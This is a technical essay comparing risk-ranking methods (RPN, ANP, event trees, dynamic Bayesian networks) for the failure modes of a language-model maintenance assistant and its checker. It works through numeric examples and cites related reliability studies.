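One solution is to assign the harm only to the failure that directly causes it. The checker doesn't damage any machines itself, so F3 would start with no points and could receive them only through its links. With RPNs and links weighted equally, the scores become 180 for F2, 148 for F1, 100 for F4 and 38 for F3, which moves the checker's failure from second place to last.

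That goes too far, because a bad checker makes F2 harder to detect, and this network covers only occurrence. The team would need a second network to represent detection. Still, F3's second place depended on counting its harm separately from F2's.

Occurrence ratings can cause double counting in another way. F2's measured rate of 1.2% includes the cases that F1 caused. This is acceptable in the maintenance team's network, because the points F2 passes back to F1 are subtracted from F2. Karamoozian and Wu's multiplication subtracts nothing from F2, so the link from F1 to F2 counts twice, raising F2's score through its occurrence rating and F1's score through its ANP weight.

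Severity ratings need the same care. The worst plausible effect of F1 could be that a wrong work order leads a technician to open a pressurized pipe. If the team gave F1 a 9 for that reason, F1's rating would already include the harm from F4, and the network would then count some of it again. The team should therefore rate severity only on what a failure does directly, and write this rule at the top of the worksheet.

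### Shares don't show whether the risk is acceptable

Suppose the team cuts the rate of every failure mode by 90%. If the network uses measured rates, each failure mode's share of occurrence stays the same, and so does every priority. The ranking would also stay the same if all four failure modes became ten times as common and the factory had to shut the assistant down.

De Felice and Petrillo present their ANP model as a way to reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level. The priorities can help the railway decide which components to maintain first, but they can't show when the risk has become acceptable. Alcalá and colleagues similarly warn that a low weight doesn't make a factor irrelevant, because the weights only compare the 13 factors on the list.

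Silvestri and colleagues add up the RPNs of all the risks in a company and look for the set of repairs that reduces this sum most for the least money. They use ANP with five criteria: the RPN, the cost and effectiveness of preventing an accident, and the cost and effectiveness of protecting people from it. Including cost is sensible because the largest risk isn't always the best one to spend money on.

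The sum of the RPNs has no unit, so you can't use it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. In one example from Silvestri and colleagues, repairs lower occurrence from 8 to 6 and detection from 5 to 4. The RPN falls from 280 to 168, which they call a 40% reduction in risk. On the maintenance team's occurrence scale, where each level doubles the rate, the change in occurrence alone would cut the risk by about 75%.

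The team needs absolute numbers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If technicians ask 200 questions a day, 1.2% of the answers contain an unsupported instruction, and 55% of those get past both the checker and the technician, then about 1.3 unsupported instructions a day go unnoticed. A plant manager can decide whether that rate is tolerable, but can't decide this from F2's priority of 0.236.

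## Choosing a ranking method for an AI system

A causal probability model assigns a probability to each event given the events that cause it. The team can use it to calculate how often a chain of failures ends in harm, which gives the plant manager a number with a unit. The team can then lower one probability, as a repair would, and calculate how much harm the repair would prevent. Ranking repairs this way is closer to the decision the team has to make than ranking failures.

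### Wrong work orders per 1,000 questions

The simplest model of this kind is an event tree, which starts from one event and branches wherever the next step can go right or wrong. Suppose the maintenance team had drawn one before it measured anything, using round-number guesses for a single question.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| F1: the assistant retrieves a superseded procedure | 0.04 |
| F2: the instruction is wrong, after F1 | 0.5 |
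| F2: the instruction is wrong, without F1 | 0.01 |
| F3: the checker passes a wrong answer | 0.3 |
| F4: a passed error becomes a work order | 0.2 |

F2 is broader here than on the worksheet, because it includes an outdated step that the language model copies faithfully from the page. A wrong instruction can come about with or without F1, so the team adds the two cases:

0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0296.

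The checker then has to pass the error, and the error has to get into an order:

0.0296 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00178,

or 1.78 wrong work orders per 1,000 questions.

The team should give the manager this rate for a stated period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look low-risk per interaction and high-risk over a year. At 200 questions a day, a 0.18% chance of a wrong order per question means a 30% chance of at least one wrong order each day, and about 89 in a year of 250 working days.

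The guesses also assume that the checker misses 30% of errors, whatever their cause. That is doubtful, because when the retrieved text is out of date, the checker reads the same outdated source as the language model. If it therefore misses 60% of the errors that come from F1, the rate rises to 2.98 per 1,000 and the value of some repairs changes.

| Repair | Wrong orders per 1,000, checker misses 30% of all errors | Cut | Wrong orders per 1,000, checker misses 60% of errors from F1 | Cut |
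|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.78 | – | 2.98 | – |
| Halve F1 | 1.19 | 33% | 1.79 | 40% |
| Halve F2 without F1 | 1.49 | 16% | 2.69 | 10% |
| Halve F3 | 0.89 | 50% | 1.49 | 50% |
| Halve F4 | 0.89 | 50% | 1.49 | 50% |

F2 has the highest RPN on the worksheet, but halving F2 does the least good. About two thirds of the wrong instructions start with a superseded procedure, and work on F2's other causes doesn't prevent those. This result depends on what counts as repairing F2. A change that also halved the 0.5 would cut wrong orders by 50%, but a better language model may not achieve that, because the model is supposed to copy the page it is given.

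F3 and F4 tie because every wrong order in this tree must pass through both. The influence map couldn't represent this. Accounting for the work each fix takes would break the tie and could also change the rest of the ranking. If halving F1 takes one week and halving F3 takes three, halving F1 gives a 33% cut per week of work and halving F3 gives about 17%.

### Choosing repairs together

Even a correct ranking of single repairs can lead to a poor plan. Suppose the team can make only two of three repairs, and the checker has the weakness described above. Deleting every superseded procedure would cut wrong orders by 80%. Giving the checker its own copy of the current procedures would cut them by 40%, and halving F2's other causes would cut them by 10%.

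A team working down this list would choose the first two and cut wrong orders by 80%, because a checker with better sources adds nothing once the old procedures are deleted. Deleting the old procedures and working on F2 would cut wrong orders by 90%.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, makes the related argument that priority lists generally use money badly when the benefits of repairs are uncertain and correlated. Two repairs might both rely on the same supplier's list of revisions, for instance, and both fail if the list is wrong. Cox recommends choosing a portfolio of repairs instead of working down a priority list. With only four failure modes, the team can calculate the harm that would remain after each affordable combination of repairs, which it can't do from RPNs or ANP priorities.

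### How exact the probabilities have to be

All of these results rest on guesses, but some would hold even if the guesses were very different. In this tree, halving the rate of F3 or F4 always cuts wrong orders by 50%, while halving F1 or the other causes of F2 always cuts them by less, because each accounts for only some of the wrong instructions. The team could therefore rank F3 and F4 above the others without knowing any of the rates.

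The order of F1 and F2 is less secure. With a checker that treats all errors alike, halving F1 does more good only if

P(F1) × P(wrong instruction after F1) > P(wrong instruction without F1).

Here the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.01, so F1 comes first. The team's later measurements reverse this order. The team found F1 in 2.8% of answers, and in the 200-question test, old procedures led to an unsupported instruction 8.5% of the time, compared with 1% for current ones. These results lower the left side to 0.0024. Halving F1 would cut wrong orders by 9%, while halving F2's other causes would cut them by 40%.

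Much of the difference comes from the definition of F2. The test counted only instructions that no source supports, while the tree also counts outdated steps copied from the page. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model's reliability as dependent on a stated definition of failure and on the mix of tasks the model receives in use. The team needs to settle both before it argues about F1 and F2. The broader definition is better for this decision because an outdated step can hurt a technician even if a source supports it.

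Teams with little data can rate failures in wide bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends estimating likelihood and severity to the nearest order of magnitude when there is no failure record to calculate them from. If the team knew only that F1's rate lay between 1% and 10%, it couldn't rank F1 against F2, but it could still start with the checker.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. They suggest that when two models disagree about the expected damage but agree on the best intervention, the agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. That is true for choosing repairs, but it doesn't help the plant manager decide whether 89 wrong orders a year are too many.

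### Adding the loop

The tree leaves out the last link in the example, in which wrong orders enter the store and make F1 more likely. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each event. It has the same limitation because its arrows cannot form a loop.

*Gene regulatory network inference* (2018), a survey of ways to work out how genes control one another, describes the usual solution, a dynamic Bayesian network. Its arrows run from one point in time to a later one, so feedback no longer creates a loop. For the assistant, an arrow would run from this week's F4 to next week's F1.

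Suppose technicians ask 1,000 questions a week, and each wrong order causes five extra retrievals of a superseded procedure in the following week, after which someone archives it. The first version of the tree gives a starting rate of 1.78 wrong orders per 1,000 questions. The loop raises the rate to 2.04 in the second week, and it settles at 2.08, about 17% above the starting rate.

If nobody archives the orders, their effects accumulate, and wrong orders increase by about 15% a week, doubling in five weeks. The growth slows once many questions already bring up old procedures. Archiving old orders therefore matters more than the first calculation suggested. ANP includes the loop but can't distinguish between the cases with and without archiving, because its shares always add up to 1.

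A model of how a system changes over time needs further assumptions. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), a study of operators in nuclear power plants, names the two that analysts commonly make: the probabilities stay the same at every step, and the next state depends only on the present one. The team would break the first assumption if it changed the language model halfway through. To satisfy the second, it would have to include the number of wrong orders already in the store in the present state.

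### Probability models of AI systems

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this approach on an AI system. It studies software that reads a regulator's web pages and lists the official hazard statements for a chemical. Three language models read the same page separately, and the software keeps each statement that at least two of them report. The study tests whether this vote is more reliable than the best of the three models on its own.

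Each model ran ten times on nine substances. For substances with two or more hazard statements, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. A Bayesian network built from these results also accounted for causes of failure the models share and for errors in the voting step. The vote's estimated failure rate was 3.6% to 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. Voting protected against the weakest model but wasn't clearly better than the best one. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

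The actual votes failed once in 90. A range fitted to those votes, 1.2% to 5.0%, overlaps the prediction. Because the prediction and the votes came from the same runs, the overlap shows only that the network is consistent with its own data. Repeated runs on one page also aren't independent, and when Tunctürk and colleagues counted by substance instead of by run, the ranges became too wide to distinguish the vote from GPT-5-mini.

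In the only vote that failed, one model's call was lost and one of the other two models omitted a statement. The network was built for three working models, so it did not include this failure.

Teams can also learn probabilities from logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats an agent's run as a series of moves between states, such as planning, calling a tool and reading the result, until the run succeeds or fails. A program groups the steps into states and counts how often each state follows another. An agent may return to an earlier state, so the method can represent retries. An engineer can then change some of the probabilities, for example to represent a backup search tool, and estimate the effect without rerunning the whole benchmark.

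The method also tests whether the next step depends only on the current state, and warns the engineer if it doesn't. On seven controlled sets of runs, its predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of the actual rates in the half of the data it hadn't used. It hasn't yet been tested on logs from widely used agent benchmarks, so it's too early to say how well it handles messier systems.

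Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, use a time-based model to measure how much controls help. They divide the chance of catastrophe without the controls by the chance with them. For a warehouse robot the result is 1.53, so the controls prevent about a third of catastrophes within the period studied. When they weakened one control at a time, the robot's risk rose most with weak response or detection, and the risk for an agent handling loan documents rose most with weak detection.

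This ratio has a clear meaning, but their final risk score doesn't. They calculate the score by multiplying frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and amplification, then dividing by the ratio. The robot scores 2,563,283 and the loan agent 966,412. Karim and colleagues say that the scores are uncalibrated and suitable only for comparison, and that the calculation treats the multiplied factors as independent. The score therefore has many of the same problems as the RPN. They also studied both systems over 0.75 seconds, which is sensible for a robot that has to stop in time but strange for an agent that handles loan documents. The penalty for poor monitoring hardly affects the loan agent's score over so short a period.

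### Missing data and contested scenarios

When there are no logs, people have to estimate the probabilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the damage from cyberattacks that use AI by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage per success. Experts estimate these quantities independently and revise them after discussion, and a simulation combines their ranges into a range for the total damage.

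One such model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is a good test for carelessness, and the maintenance team could copy it. But the test used only one reviewer, and an expert's ability to recognise planted errors doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

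Experts also have to say how the probabilities depend on each other. The number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from 10 for 5 quantities to 45 for 10. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Adding dependencies doesn't always improve a model, because each one needs another estimate, and a detailed model built on poor estimates can look more accurate than it is.

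Results for the gravest risks can't be checked against records, as a flood model's can, because the AI catastrophes being modeled haven't happened. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate the experts, an approach Jackson and colleagues find promising but circular.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains why engineers can't use the methods of older industries unchanged. They can calculate the risk of a power failure from the known failure rates of transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and its behaviour may change with each new release. This objection is weaker for the maintenance assistant, because the team treats the language model as a single component and measures its errors from outside. It is much stronger for an agent that can find routes to its goal that are missing from the diagram.

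People may also disagree about which scenarios belong in the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that one risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, and that there is no settled way to express such a family in one or more numbers. A model that covers only some of the scenarios will usually underestimate the total risk.

The maintenance team's tree has this fault because it counts only wrong work orders, and a technician can also follow a wrong answer without a work order. In the first version of the tree, 8.88 of every 1,000 questions end with a wrong answer reaching a technician, and 1.78 of those errors also become wrong orders. Suppose the team counts one unit of harm for each wrong answer that reaches a technician and two more for each wrong order. Halving F3 still cuts the total by 50%, but halving F4 now cuts it by only 14%, so adding this one branch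 moves F4 from joint first to last.

### The four methods compared

| | RPN | Severity-first ordering | ANP | Causal probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on the example | F2, F3, F4, F1 | F4, F2, F1, F3 | F2, F3, F1, F4 with RPNs and links weighted equally; F1, F2, F3, F4 with links only | F3 and F4 tied, F1, F2 |
| Inputs | Three ratings per failure mode | The same ratings | Comparisons of influence, plus ratings if they are to count | The probability of each step given its causes, and a measure of harm |
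| Dependence | Ignored | Ignored | Shares of influence, including loops | Conditional probabilities, including failures that must occur together; loops need a model over time |
| Meaning of the output | A score with no unit | An order | A share of total priority | Expected harm per question or per year |
| Main way of going wrong | The numbering of the scales decides the order | One point of severity outweighs everything else | Judgements are consistent but mistaken, or someone draws the map carelessly | The model omits a chain, or a guess passes for a measurement |

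The last column ranks repairs of a stated size and the others rank failure modes, so their orders can differ without any of them being wrong. F4 is still the failure with the worst effect. But a team that uses any of these lists to choose repairs is treating it as a forecast of what those repairs will achieve, and only the probability model makes that forecast explicit enough to test.

### When each method is defensible

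Some failures shouldn't be in the ranking. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. The factory could require an engineer to approve every work order on pressurised equipment, wherever F4 ranks. For a catastrophic AI failure that nobody has observed, a fixed limit is easier to defend than a rank, because the rank would depend on a probability that nobody knows.

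For the remaining failures, the choice of method depends on the length of the list. With hundreds of rows, sorting by severity first is a reasonable way to make a shortlist, as long as the team adds rows like F3 that the sorting would leave out.

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns against relying on categories when one risk may be many times larger than another. If the team suspects such a gap, it should estimate those risks numerically, even if only roughly.

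A probability model of 300 failure modes would be impractical. An event with 3 possible causes needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with 10 needs 1,024. Simplifying rules, such as assuming that each cause acts separately, reduce the number. It's usually better to model only the few most important outcomes and the chains of failures that lead to them.

Such a model is the best choice when the team can count failures at the main steps, or can state ranges for them that don't change the order of repairs. The maintenance team meets this condition because it has four failure modes, a known chain and several measurements. It should start with the checker, which ranks first or joint first in every version of the tree. When the consequences are serious and the rates are guesses, a team should build two or three models with different assumptions and act first on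 the repairs that rank high in all of them.

ANP is defensible when failures influence one another, the people who run the system understand how, and nobody can yet express that influence as a rate. It suits a list of about ten items and decisions that are easy to reverse, such as where to look for upstream causes or what to measure next. The RPN is defensible for comparing two versions of a whole system, or when a customer requires it. Neither method alone justifies leaving a severe failure unaddressed.

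### When to rank again

Jackson and colleagues report that participants at their workshop generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed calendar isn't enough. Their examples include a more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, and the failure of an assumption. The maintenance team already reviews its ratings when the model or prompt changes. Tunctürk and colleagues would also recalculate when the mix of uses changes, and they suggest making the result a condition of release.

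The team can record each assumption, the evidence for it, and the value at which the ranking would change. With the original guesses, F1 ranks above F2 only while the assistant retrieves superseded procedures for more than 2% of questions. If the rate in a monthly sample falls below 2%, the team recalculates. It should also recalculate after any incident that doesn't fit a branch of the tree, such as the lost call in the hazard-statement software.

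A successful repair is also a reason to recalculate. Once the team has halved F1 from 4% to 2%, halving it again would cut the remaining wrong orders by 25%, the same as halving F2's other causes.
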